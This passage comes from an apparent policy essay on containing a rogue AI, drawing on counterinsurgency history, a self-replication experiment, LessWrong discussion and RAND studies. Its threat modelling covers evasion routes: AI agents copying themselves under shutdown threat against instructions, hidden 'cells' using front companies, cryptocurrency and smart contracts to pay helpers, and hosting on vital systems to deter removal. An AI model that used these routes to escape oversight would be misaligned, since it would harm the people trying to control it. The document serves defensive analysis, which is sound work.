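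These failures are weak evidence about current systems, because the report dates from February 2026 but none of the models in this test is newer than mid-2025. The agents also had a much easier task than a rogue AI would. They already had permission to create deployments, so they did not have to break into anything, and the cluster supplied the computers. They probably copied only the agent's program. The weights of Claude and GPT-4o are private, so the agents using those models must have been calling a model that ran elsewhere, and the provider could have stopped every copy at once by refusing the calls.

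The experiment also doesn't show that the agents wanted to survive. Their instructions told them to keep the service running, and a competent engineer might also start a second deployment to do that. An earlier version of the same project, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), asked agents to keep a service running under heavy demand without telling them to copy themselves. Liu and colleagues report that in variations on that test, a shortage of resources made some models copy themselves less, but the threat of a shutdown could make them start copying again even when their instructions forbade it. That is somewhat more worrying, though the scenario was still artificial.

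The 2026 test measured only host replacement. An agent that kept the service running with fewer copies, for instance by dropping unimportant requests, would have failed because it had not created a new deployment. The process that removed the copies was also very limited. It kept shrinking the original deployment and did not search for the new one, whereas an administrator could have listed every deployment in the cluster with a single command, then deleted them all.

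## How insurgents are supplied, and what cutting them off has achieved

Insurgents live off people who know they are doing so, whereas malware runs on computers whose owners usually don't know it is there. A farmer who leaves rice at the edge of the forest can stop, ask a higher price, or tell the police who collects it. A rogue AI might depend both on stolen servers, which can't decide to stop supporting it, and on people who can, such as a helper who signs for a delivery of chips.

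### Supplies that come through people

An armed movement without a state gets its supplies from several sources at once. Sympathisers give it food, money and news of army patrols. Other villagers give the same things because armed men demand them. Fighters capture weapons from police posts and careless army units, and foreign governments may send arms, cash and advisers. A neighbouring country may also provide a sanctuary where fighters can rest, train and store equipment.

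A villager can bargain with insurgents or inform on them, while the owner of an infected computer can do little except clean it. The government can make either of the villager's choices safer by posting guards or paying for information. Insurgents and the government therefore compete for the villager's cooperation, and this kind of competition is rare with botnets.

The province of Anbar in western Iraq shows how much the host's choice can matter. Al-Qaeda in Iraq flourished there until early 2007, with help from routes through Syria, according to Ben Connable and Martin Libicki's *How Insurgencies End* (RAND, 2010). Then tribal militias turned against it, and American and Iraqi troops moved into small posts from which they could control the roads. Within a year it had lost the province. Connable and Libicki doubt that closing the Syrian border would have done the same. The insurgents needed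 local people to leave them alone, but they needed little from abroad. The countryside was full of munitions from before the war, many insurgents were former soldiers who needed little training, and they could build bombs in any garage.

Insurgents who mistreat the civilians they depend on can lose their support. In the RAND cases, movements that used terror indiscriminately won 5 times and lost 11, while those that chose their targets more carefully won 14 times and lost 8. This resembles a parasite's trade-off between exploiting a host and keeping it, although civilians can also turn to the army for help.

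### What the comparative studies found

Connable and Libicki compared 89 insurgencies. They started from an academic list of 127, dropped some and added others. In 2006, RAND analysts recorded each case's outcome and features such as outside support. Governments had won 28, insurgents had won 26, 19 had mixed outcomes and 16 were still going on. The table shows how outcomes varied with sanctuary. "Involuntary" means the neighbouring state did not want the insurgents there but could not remove them.

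| Outcome | No sanctuary | Involuntary sanctuary | Voluntary sanctuary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government won | 13 | 3 | 12 |
| Mixed | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Insurgents won | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Still going on | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Among cases with a clear winner, insurgents won 20 of 32 with voluntary sanctuary and 3 of 16 with no sanctuary. (RAND's text gives lower rates for what it calls decided cases, apparently because it includes mixed outcomes.) Involuntary sanctuary seems to have helped less than voluntary sanctuary, perhaps because a willing neighbour often provides arms and money as well. But only six cases of involuntary sanctuary had a clear winner, so the difference could easily be chance.

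Foreign sponsorship shows a similar pattern. Insurgents with a state sponsor won about twice as many decided cases as they lost. Those whose sponsor withdrew completely won one for every four they lost, and those who never had a sponsor won 3 and lost 18.

*Victory Has a Thousand Fathers* (2010), by a second group at RAND, compared 30 insurgencies that began and ended between 1978 and 2008 to find which government practices went with victory. It distinguished popular support (the population's sympathy) from tangible support (recruits, equipment and money). Popular support mattered, but the ability to cut off tangible support was the best predictor of a government victory. The two kinds of support often go together, because sympathisers are the most likely to give. But a rich foreign backer can keep a movement fighting after it has lost the population's sympathy, and popular movements can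 still run out of ammunition.

*Paths to Victory* (Paul, Clarke and colleagues, 2013) extended the comparison to 71 insurgencies that ended between 1944 and 2010. For their main results, they used 59 of these, excluding cases with unclear outcomes and those in which they judged that the government was fighting the tide of history, such as the last colonial wars. Governments won 28 of the 59. Every winning government had substantially reduced the insurgents' tangible support, shown commitment to winning, and shown that it could adapt. No losing government had done all three.

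That result looks almost too good, and the way the cases were coded may be part of the reason. One sign of reduced support was that the insurgents could no longer maintain their numbers, which is nearly the same thing as losing. An army that is winning for some other reason will also capture stores, frighten off donors and discourage recruits. *Victory Has a Thousand Fathers* similarly reports that the balance of good and bad practices predicted all 30 outcomes. With so few cases and so many practices to score, researchers who know who won can probably find a total that separates winners from losers. Testing the same scorecard on wars that had not yet ended would be more convincing.

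A government may also sponsor a movement because it expects the movement to win, and drop it when it starts to lose. Connable and Libicki warn that their findings are correlations and may not show causes.

The Greek civil war is more informative than most cases because the sponsor withdrew for reasons that had little to do with the fighting. Greek communists had used Yugoslavia as a base and a source of weapons. In July 1949 the Yugoslav leader, Tito, closed the border after the Greek party sided with Moscow in his quarrel with Stalin. The war was over by the end of the year. But the insurgents had already switched from guerrilla tactics to holding ground with about 20,000 light infantry, against a Greek army that had grown to almost 200,000 and had a better commander than before. Losing Yugoslavia probably hastened their defeat, but nobody knows how long they would have lasted with the border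 open.

### Malaya: separating guerrillas from their food

The British campaign in Malaya is the standard example of defeating an insurgency by cutting off its supplies. The Malayan Communist Party began an armed revolt against colonial rule in 1948. Its guerrillas, most of them ethnic Chinese, lived in the jungle and depended on about half a million Chinese farmers who had settled along its edge without legal title to the land. A civilian organisation called the Min Yuen collected food, money and information from these farmers and took them to the guerrillas' camps. The guerrillas received almost nothing from abroad.

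In 1950 the director of operations, Harold Briggs, began moving the farmers into what the government called New Villages. There were eventually more than 400, with fences, guards and a curfew. Police searched workers at the gates to stop them taking rice out to the fields. Shopkeepers had to puncture tins when they sold them, so that the food would spoil before anyone could store it in the jungle. In some districts the authorities allowed only communal kitchens to handle rice, because cooked rice goes bad within a day or two in that climate.

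The guerrillas tried to adapt in similar ways to the blockaded states. Some units cleared plots in the deep jungle and grew their own food, but this left fewer people to fight. The clearings were also visible from the air, and British aircraft sprayed some of them with herbicide. In late 1951, the party ordered its units to do less damage to civilians' livelihoods because it had realised that the damage was losing it support. Incidents fell from more than 6,000 in 1951 to about 1,200 in 1953. The emergency formally ended in 1960, although a remnant of the guerrillas survived across the Thai border and did not make peace until 1989.

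Civilians suffered much of the harm. Soldiers often gave families only a few hours to leave and then burned their houses. The authorities detained thousands of people without trial and deported thousands more to China. After an ambush near the town of Tanjong Malim in 1952, the high commissioner, Gerald Templer, confined its residents to their homes for 22 hours a day and cut their rice ration. The government imposed shortages on civilians so that the guerrillas would also run short.

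Historians disagree about how much of the success came from food control. Karl Hack argues that resettlement and control of the population had broken the revolt's momentum by 1952, before Templer's better-known effort to win "hearts and minds" could have had much effect. Others give more weight to Templer's leadership, propaganda and the promise of independence, which came in 1957. Malaya also suited the method unusually well, because the suppliers belonged to a minority that the authorities could identify and move, and high prices for rubber and tin during the Korean War helped to pay for the new settlements. The South Vietnamese government tried something similar with its "strategic hamlets" in 1962, but many were badly guarded and had insurgents living inside the fence, and the programme collapsed within about two years.

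Food control also exploited guerrillas' need to eat every day, which forced them to keep meeting suppliers who might be informers. An AI that pays rent every day has similarly regular contact with its suppliers, but a dormant one has none.

### Vietnam: needs too small to cut off

From 1965 to 1968, American aircraft bombed roads, railways and depots in North Vietnam to stop supplies from reaching communist forces in South Vietnam. For longer, they also bombed the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of tracks that ran south through Laos. In August 1967, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, explained to a Senate subcommittee why the bombing was not working. Intelligence analysts had estimated that, at the current level of fighting, the forces in the South needed only about 15 tons of supplies a day from outside, or six loads for a 2.5-ton truck. Official estimates at the time put those forces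 at nearly 300,000 people, so this came to about 45 grams per person per day.

The figure was so low because most of what they used came from inside South Vietnam. They grew rice there, bought it or collected it as tax, and they captured some of their weapons. They also chose when most battles took place, so they could fight less when ammunition was short.

McNamara had a motive for choosing a low estimate, since he was resisting pressure from the generals for heavier bombing. American intelligence was also poor. Captured shipping records later showed that far more arms had come through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville, a second route that bombing North Vietnam did not affect, than the CIA had believed. But McNamara's argument does not depend on the exact number, because he told the senators that even five times his estimate would need only a few trucks.

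If S is the amount that would arrive without interference and n is the amount the recipients need, they run short only if an attacker stops more than a fraction 1 − n/S of the supply. The table applies this formula to the 15 tons and to some invented cases, including an AI that could rent up to 100,000 accelerators if nobody interfered.

| Recipient | Needs | Could otherwise get | Share the attacker must stop |
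|---|---|---|---|
| Guerrillas | 15 tons a day | 300 tons a day | 95% |
| Conventional army | 150 tons a day | 300 tons a day | 50% |
| AI with one small copy | 2 accelerators | 100,000 | 99.998% |
| AI with a large fleet | 50,000 accelerators | 100,000 | 50% |

The insurgents in the first and third rows don't have to reallocate anything to survive, because the little that gets through is enough. An AI with no civilian sector could therefore withstand a blockade that cut off almost everything it might have used, if it wanted only to survive.

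The second row has a rough historical parallel in the Vietnam War. In the spring of 1972, North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery, which use a lot of fuel and shells. The United States mined the port of Haiphong and bombed the railways from China. The political scientist Robert Pape, in *Bombing to Win* (1996), argues that air power worked much better that year than in the 1960s because a conventional army needs large, steady supplies. Bombers also attacked the invading troops directly, and South Vietnamese soldiers held several important towns, so the campaign against supplies was only partly responsible for the outcome. Still, North Vietnam's shift to conventional warfare made its supply lines a better target.

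The Vietnamese case supports only a narrow claim. The forces in the South needed little from outside, but they had something like an economy inside the country, with farmers who grew the rice and officials who taxed it. North Vietnam also had its own economy, along with Soviet and Chinese aid. A rogue AI with one hidden copy would be a clearer example of an opponent with small needs, but no historical case matches it closely.

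### When insurgents tax and govern

Some insurgents eventually capture territory and govern it. The group that lost Anbar in 2007 later became the Islamic State, which captured Mosul in June 2014 and for a time ruled several million people in Iraq and Syria. It collected taxes, sold oil, ran courts and paid salaries. *Caliphate in Decline* (2017), by Stefan Heissner, Peter Neumann and colleagues, estimates its income in millions of dollars.

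| Source of income | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and fees | 300–400 | 400–800 | 200–400 |
| Oil | 150–450 | 435–550 | 200–250 |
| Looting, confiscations and fines | 500–1,000 | 200–350 | 110–190 |
| Kidnapping | 20–40 | unknown | 10–30 |
| Total | 970–1,890 | 1,035–1,700 | 520–870 |

These estimates are rough and have wide ranges because the evidence is incomplete, but they suggest that the group changed how it supported itself. In 2014 its largest source of income was plunder, which a group can take only once from the same bank. By 2015 most of its income came from taxes and oil, which continue as long as the group holds the territory. Foreign donations were too small to matter, so the usual method of pressing a sponsor to withdraw support would have achieved little.

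The Islamic State could also reallocate resources. When its income fell, it raised fees on residents, and around the end of 2015 it told its fighters that it was halving their pay. Blockaded governments had protected their armies by making civilians bear the loss, but the Islamic State made both groups bear it. It may have already taken what it could from civilians, or judged that fighters would stay for reasons other than money.

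Having an economy gave the Islamic State's enemies more to attack. The American-led coalition bombed oil wells, refineries, convoys of tanker trucks and buildings in Mosul where the group stored cash. The Iraqi government kept paying its employees in occupied areas until the middle of 2015, and the Islamic State took a share of their salaries. Ending the payments reduced the group's income but also hurt the employees. Above all, the group had to defend cities against armies with air support. By November 2016 it had lost 62 percent of its peak territory in Iraq, by the coalition's count, and in March 2019 it lost its last town in Syria. Its income collapsed, but so did its costs, since it no longer had cities to run. It survived as a smaller underground movement, with fewer fighters to pay and far fewer targets for its enemies to bomb.

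### Hidden AI groups as insurgent cells

A discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, applied the comparison with insurgents directly to AI. It began on 31 May 2024, when Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that an AI able to earn its own rent and adapt to attacks could become like an endemic virus, because it would need to persist in only one place to spread again. A commenter replied that such an AI would operate on the fringes of society with far less compute than the leading companies, and would fall behind unless it grew, which would attract the police.

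Hjalmar Wijk, who does threat modelling at METR, took a position between these two. He thought AI agents of roughly human ability could recruit people to buy accelerators, set up fake start-ups, and rent space from operators who ask few questions. If they worked as "dozens or hundreds of separate 'cells'", each with its own security, the authorities might never find them all. He noted that governments have found insurgent groups and hacker networks very hard to eliminate completely, even with great effort.

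Wijk expected the world to shut the cells out of most of the supply of accelerators, and their position to get worse as the makers of newer chips took more care over who received them. He did not claim that the cells could take over or cause a disaster. His view is compatible with much of the commenter's, because he was mainly discussing whether the cells could survive, while the commenter was mainly discussing whether they could compete.

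A rogue AI's survival depends mostly on how many chips it has, while its ability to keep up with other AI systems depends on its share of the world's chips. Suppose it holds 1 percent of the world's accelerators and never gets another, while the world's stock doubles every year. After three years its share is an eighth of a percent, but it has as many chips as before (if none have failed) and can run as many copies. Absolute numbers also mattered most to the survival of the guerrillas in South Vietnam. The AI's share would affect its survival too if defenders used their growing stock of chips to search for the cells.

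The comparison with cells is weakest on hardware. Insurgents can use old rifles, home-made bombs and ordinary food, while an AI needs one kind of product that a few companies make. Wijk pointed out that there are many untracked accelerators, including the graphics cards in gaming computers. But the number a cell needs depends on the model. In the same discussion, Wijk considered running a very large model, with weights of about ten terabytes, on 20 servers with eight H100s each, joined by fairly ordinary data-centre connections. He thought this would probably work, though not obviously, with the chips running at perhaps a quarter of their capacity or less.

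That is 160 accelerators for one copy, which would cost about $11,500 a day at the $3 per accelerator-hour assumed earlier. A hundred such cells would need 16,000 accelerators, drawing up to 11 megawatts before cooling. A network of hundreds of hidden cells is therefore much easier to imagine with small models than with the largest ones. The estimate does suggest that a copy could be spread over more ordinary machines than its size implies, although they would still need fast links.

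Recruitment would be easier for an AI in one respect. A guerrilla army may need years to replace an experienced commander, while an AI can start another copy as soon as it has a machine to run it on, so its numbers are limited by how many machines it can use.

Copies of an AI might also be more loyal than guerrillas. In Malaya, the government offered rewards to guerrillas who surrendered, and some led patrols back to their old camps. Connable and Libicki treat rising defections as one of the best signs that a war is turning. Copies that share an aim may have no interest in a reward or an amnesty. But investigators who seized one copy could run it repeatedly in a controlled setting and observe how it chooses hiding places. If the other cells contained the same model, the findings would apply to all of them, whereas a captured guerrilla could reveal much less about comrades he had never met.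 Wijk's suggestion that each cell work out its own security would help only if copies of the same model came up with different plans.

The human helpers would be as likely to defect as anyone else, and whether their neighbours informed on them might depend on how much harm the AI did. Another commenter on Segerie's post put the chance that humanity would hunt down all autonomous AIs at only about 60 percent, partly because the public might not care about AIs that seemed to be minding their own business. In the RAND cases, insurgents who spared civilians also did better. A quiet AI that paid its bills might give its hosts little reason to report it, even if they suspected what it was.

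An AI would not have territory as the Islamic State did, because every machine it ran on would be in a country whose police could enter the building. The closest equivalent would be a government that knew about the AI and chose to protect it. In RAND's figures, insurgents with willing protection won far more often than those with none, and a government that sheltered an AI could also give it electricity, legal cover and chips. A government that had failed to notice the AI would offer less, and other governments could press it to look harder.

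## Who can be pressured to stop hosting a rogue AI, and at what cost

Most of a rogue AI's hosts would probably stop supporting it if somebody warned them, gave them a legal order or made it expensive to continue. The table gives rough estimates for six kinds of host. The times start when investigators find the host, and that search may take longer than all the later steps.

| Host | Main lever | Time to act once found | Likely gap |
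|---|---|---|---|
| Owners who don't know | A warning, or disconnection by their internet provider | Days to weeks | Owners who ignore warnings |
| Firms that rent out compute | A request, then a legal order | Hours to days | False identities, small providers abroad |
| Payment services and exchanges | Frozen accounts | Hours to weeks | Cryptocurrency that the AI holds itself |
| Private owners of accelerators | Sales records and searches | Weeks to months | Chips with no record of their owner |
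| Human accomplices | Prosecution, rewards, amnesty | Weeks to years | Helpers who don't know they work for an AI |
| Governments that refuse to act | Diplomacy, sanctions, sabotage | Months to years | Powerful states |

### Owners who don't know

An organisation that finds a rogue AI on its servers has every reason to remove it, but experience with ordinary security problems suggests that a warning often isn't enough. In 2014, Durumeric and colleagues emailed the operators of servers with Heartbleed, a serious flaw in common encryption software. *The Matter of Heartbleed* reports that about 40 percent of them then fixed it, compared with 27 percent of a group that had not yet received the email.

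Disconnection works better. For *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Çetin and colleagues worked with an internet provider whose customers had cameras and other devices infected with the Mirai botnet. When the provider cut customers off from almost everything except a page explaining the problem, 92 percent got rid of the infection within two weeks. Emails made no measurable difference. More than half of the customers who received no message also lost the infection, probably because restarting a device removes Mirai. Restarting a server would not remove a rogue AI that had saved its weights to disk. But a machine that can run a large model usually belongs to an organisation with technical staff, who may respond better than the owner of a home camera.

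Governments can also act without waiting for the owner. In April 2021 a US court allowed the FBI to delete hackers' back doors from hundreds of email servers before telling the owners. The FBI did not repair the flaw that had let the hackers in, and an AI removed this way could return.

### How much compute the largest firms own

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. If all five searched their data centres for a rogue AI, they could cut it off from most of the world's supply within days of learning what to look for.

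The remaining 29 percent is still a lot of computing power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit that converts each chip's performance into that of an Nvidia H100, so about 4.4 million lie outside the five companies. A fleet of 1,000 H100s would be about 1/4,400 of that, and a small copy needs only one or two. The estimates rest partly on financial reports and analysts' guesses, and they leave out the graphics cards in gaming computers.

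The number of chips beyond the five companies' reach almost certainly grew, even though the rest of the world's share fell from 37 percent to 29 percent. For that to happen, the world total only had to rise by more than 28 percent.

A company that owns a chip may not know what runs on it. Epoch AI points out that Google divides its chips between its own AI research, its other products and outside customers. A cloud company can close a customer's account in minutes, but it may have thousands of customers whose workloads look much like those of a rogue AI that sells software or answers questions.

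Chip manufacturing is more concentrated than cloud computing. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the supply chain, measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of firms' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Cloud infrastructure scores 1,410, although three firms hold 63 percent of it. The specialized memory used in AI accelerators scores 4,174, because three firms make all of it. One company supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, though that figure comes from a 2021 source. Pressure on these manufacturers could keep an AI from getting new chips, but it would take years to have much effect on an AI that already had working ones.

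### What the law makes providers find out

Until November 2026, American export law controlled where advanced chips went but left it unclear who could rent them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing over a network fell outside the export rules, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could therefore rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there began serving customers in China. Ordinary companies had replaced one source of compute with another, mostly in the open. An October 2023 rule did not settle whether this was allowed,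 and regulators took another three years to address the question directly.

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million points of "total processing performance" to a company based in China or another restricted country. An H100 scores about 15,800 points, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Suppliers must also ask data centres about their customers. If a data centre refuses to answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers may have to find out about their customers' customers too.

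The rule does not target rogue AIs. A front company in Ohio with no foreign owner could rent any number of accelerators without triggering it, and a Chinese-owned one could rent 500 H100s in Malaysia if the data centre had no other restricted customers. The rule may help indirectly, because a data centre that has to trace who owns its large customers is more likely to notice a customer that nobody seems to own. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate rented compute.

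| American measure | Status in early December 2026 | Use against a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for large-scale compute serving restricted countries | In force, with 90 days for some existing arrangements | Only if its front company has restricted ownership |
| Questions to data centres about their customers | In force, as part of the same rule | Indirect |
| Remote Access Security Act | Proposal | Would put the new rule on firmer legal ground |
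| Identity checks on all foreign cloud customers | Proposed in 2024, not final by mid-2025 | Could expose a false identity |
| Location checks built into chips | Proposal | Could reveal smuggled chips |
| Export control on the most advanced models' weights | Withdrawn in November 2026 | None |

The 2024 proposal on identity checks would come closest to what defenders need. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, a statement from a digital-rights group, lists what cloud companies would have to record about foreign customers, including names, addresses, payment cards or cryptocurrency wallets, and IP addresses. Companies would also have to report customers who might be training a large model useful for cyberattacks. CDT objected that American privacy law forbids companies to disclose some of this information without a subpoena or other legal process.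 Even as proposed, the reporting duty would not cover an AI that rented machines only to run an existing model. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the control on model weights that the government withdrew in November had little practical effect, because officials had already said they would not enforce it.

Other proposals concern the chips themselves. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to track AI chips somewhat as they track fissile material, by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and adding location features to the chips' built-in software. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests that new chips should work only if they can prove their location.

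A chip could show roughly where it is by replying to messages from servers in known places. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away. This can show that a chip has left the region where its buyer promised to keep it, but it can't identify the building. It also wouldn't detect a rogue AI that had rented or hijacked a chip still in that region. The checks would mainly make smuggled chips harder to hide, and they would only work on chips made after the requirement began.

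### Payments

Defenders may be able to remove a rogue AI's profit margin by pressuring the firms that handle its money. The best-known evidence is *Click Trajectories*, a study of spam by Levchenko and colleagues (2011). They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months and traced the pharmaceuticals, counterfeit luxury goods and software that the messages advertised. They also bought some of the goods to see which banks received the money.

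The sellers used thousands of domains and many hosting companies, but three banks handled payments for more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. A seller could replace a domain in minutes for a few dollars, while replacing a bank could take days or weeks, and few banks would accept the business. Levchenko and colleagues concluded that defenders should attack the part of the business that was slowest to replace. They suggested that the banks issuing customers' cards could refuse to pay the few banks that served the sellers.

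McCoy and colleagues (2012) studied a similar tactic in practice in *Priceless*. Companies whose products the sellers were copying made test purchases, identified the bank that received the payment and complained to Visa or Mastercard, which pressed the bank to close the account. This severely damaged sellers of pirated software. One person in the trade complained that Visa was "burning us with napalm". Sellers tried to screen out test buyers, but the extra checks also put off real customers.

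A later case involved booters, the attack-for-hire websites whose domains the FBI seized. *Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2016) describes how researchers reported booters' accounts to PayPal, which closed them. Some booters shut down, and others kept opening new accounts. Taking only Bitcoin was a poor alternative. At one booter that did so, 1 or 2 percent of registered users paid, compared with 15 percent or more at two that had taken PayPal.

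Cryptocurrency is more useful to a rogue AI that mainly needs to spend money. No bank can reverse a payment or freeze coins whose owner controls the keys (Marino and Juels, 2025, *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*). Authorities can still put pressure on the exchanges that convert coins into ordinary money and on companies that hold customers' keys. Issuers of some stablecoins, which track the value of a currency such as the dollar, can freeze those coins. But users can turn to exchanges in countries with lax rules or to services that mix many people's coins to hide their origin.

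If a provider accepts cryptocurrency directly, the AI doesn't need an exchange, so the pressure has to be put on the provider. Large cloud companies generally want a card or an invoiced account, so the AI would likely turn to smaller firms. Stopping those firms from hosting it would be hard if it spends only $72 a day. It would be much harder for a fleet that spends $72,000 a day to stay with providers that don't check who their customers are.

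Holding its own coins would also make an AI easier to rob. Marino and Juels describe an agent called AIxbt that lost $100,000 in cryptocurrency after an attacker fed it a malicious command, and another that sent tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. No bank could reverse either payment. In 2021, the FBI recovered most of the Bitcoin that the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline had paid to extortionists, because the FBI had obtained the key to the wallet. Investigators who seized a machine running a rogue AI might find the keys to the AI's wallet there.

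### Owners, accomplices and governments

Private owners of accelerators are hard to pressure because there is no complete register of them. Manufacturers know their first buyers, but chips pass through resellers, second-hand markets and smugglers. Barnett proposes limits on selling chips directly to small buyers, who would be encouraged to use the cloud instead. This would keep more chips with firms that governments can supervise. But universities and small companies would lose some independence, and the policy would not affect chips already sold.

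If defenders offered paid accomplices rewards or immunity, an AI could respond by making its payments more reliable. Marino and Juels discuss smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that release money automatically when a condition is met. An AI could use one to pay a helper every week as long as a server stayed online, and the helper would not have to trust the AI. But the contract would need a service outside the blockchain to report whether the server was online, and defenders could pressure that service. Reliable payment also wouldn't make a small fee worth the risk of prison. A helper who thinks the AI is an ordinary employer might stop as soon as the police explained the situation, while one who sincerely wants the AI to survive would be harder to persuade.

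Governments that refuse to act have their own police, courts and chips. Other states can stop selling them chips, but the AI can keep running on those they already have. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project if it endangers them, including if the rival loses control of its AI. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Such threats might persuade a government to shut down a few large data centres that it could identify. They would be much less useful if the AI were on two servers that the government could not find. Attacking a nuclear-armed state could also cause a worse disaster than the AI would.

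Barnett thinks the world could probably manage a few uncooperative states through diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force. He is less optimistic if they hold large numbers of untracked chips. Even cooperative governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres.

### Society's own rationing

The hosts have a large economy with many unimportant uses of computing, which the rogue AI mostly lacks. If defenders have to isolate infected machines, they can move important work to clean ones and give up video recommendations or the training of next year's models. Olson's argument then favours the defenders, provided they can move the work in time.

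Suppose a country has 100 units of computing, and defenders have to switch off 40 of them. The country uses 50 units, worth 1 each, for entertainment, advertising and training new models. It uses 30, worth 3 each, for ordinary business, and 20, worth 10 each, for hospitals, payments and electricity. The total value is 340. All these figures are invented.

| Where the infected machines are | Value lost if work can move | Value lost if it can't |
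|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, advertising and training | 40 | 40 |
| Spread evenly | 40 | 136 |
| All 20 vital units and 20 business units | 40 | 260 |

The same shutdown eliminates 12 percent of the value in the best case and 76 percent in the worst. An AI that wanted to deter its removal would therefore choose to run on machines that do vital work and are hard to replace.

Losing a small share of computers can do a lot of harm if they run important services. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, which Microsoft put at less than 1 percent of the total. Many of them ran such services, so airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Technicians had to repair a lot of the machines by hand, and most organisations couldn't use the plentiful computing capacity elsewhere in time.

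Accelerators may be easier to ration than computers in general, because owners can postpone training without an immediate effect on the public. But Epoch AI judges that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading AI companies, so pausing their training would free only part of it. Many other firms use the rest, and a government would have to decide quickly which of their workloads mattered.

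An AI that provided a needed service would be even more disruptive to remove. A rogue AI might run a logistics company whose customers have no quick replacement, or it might be a copy of a model that thousands of hospitals and businesses use legitimately. Defenders could block every copy, which would harm all of those users, or try to identify the rogue copies, which would take time and might miss some. In either case, the people who depended on the service might oppose its removal. The colonial government in Malaya imposed shortages on villagers who had little power to object, but a modern government would have to justify shutting down the service to voters, courts and large companies.

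### What officials lacked in RAND's exercises

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency exercise four times over two months beginning in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts. They first had to respond to a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, had spread around the world and had started taking over factories.

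In every run, participants wanted to shut down infected systems and protect the rest, but they thought the government had little ability to do this. They did not know which robots, vehicles and control systems were most vulnerable, or which infrastructure to disconnect first. They also could not estimate how much harm their own emergency measures would do, and they had no established way to get manufacturers, some of them abroad, to switch off their products. A government in this position could not ration well, because it would not know which systems it could do without.

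Uncertainty about the attacker made the problem worse. Participants thought an attack by China would require preparing for a wider conflict, while a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China, and they saw no way to do both. In the second part, all four groups wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure. Participants in one run also said they could not rely on ordinary communications, because the AI had probably compromised them. Participants in two runs disagreed about the public's role. Some thought civilians should perhaps destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would destroy machines needed for the response.

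Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, but that is partly because the scenario had the AI already spread almost everywhere. The exercises are better evidence of what officials had not prepared, such as a list of vulnerable systems and a procedure for contacting manufacturers. Both would be useful against a much weaker AI or human hackers.

### Shutting down the internet

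In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines more drastic measures. He assumes an AI has spread worldwide and threatens a catastrophe, and asks what the United States could do alone and at short notice. One option is to shut down the internet, which he thinks the United States could attempt in three ways.

| Method | What it would take | How the AI might get round it |
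|---|---|---|
| Stop networks from announcing routes to each other | Control of nearly all the largest network operators, many outside the United States | Find routes through smaller networks |
| Shut down the root servers of the system that translates web names into numerical addresses | Control of 12 organisations, nine of them American | Use stored records or the numerical addresses |
| Disconnect internet exchanges and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Use satellites and private connections |

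Shutting down the root servers looks like the most practical option, but many networks keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI that had stored the addresses it needed might be barely affected even after that. Physical disconnection would be harder to evade. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but the rest could continue.

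Vermeer stresses that all three methods could at best contain the AI, and that people would then have to find and remove it without the internet. Industrial control, finance, public safety and military systems all depend on the network, so a shutdown would do serious harm whether or not it worked. It would also stop defenders from tracing payments online or warning owners who don't know their hardware is hosting the AI. The AI would lose its customers and the contact between its copies, but a copy on hidden hardware could keep running or lie dormant, probably for longer than society could tolerate the shutdown.

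Vermeer also considers nuclear explosions in space, which could damage electronics on the ground. Covering the contiguous United States with strong electromagnetic pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack. Another option is to release programs that spread to the AI's hosts and use up their computing capacity. This would be an unusual form of input denial, and the machines' owners would lose the capacity too. Vermeer considers the idea speculative and warns that people might also lose control of these programs. His paper leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which he thinks would probably be better when defenders know where the AI is.

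### Keeping the ability to act

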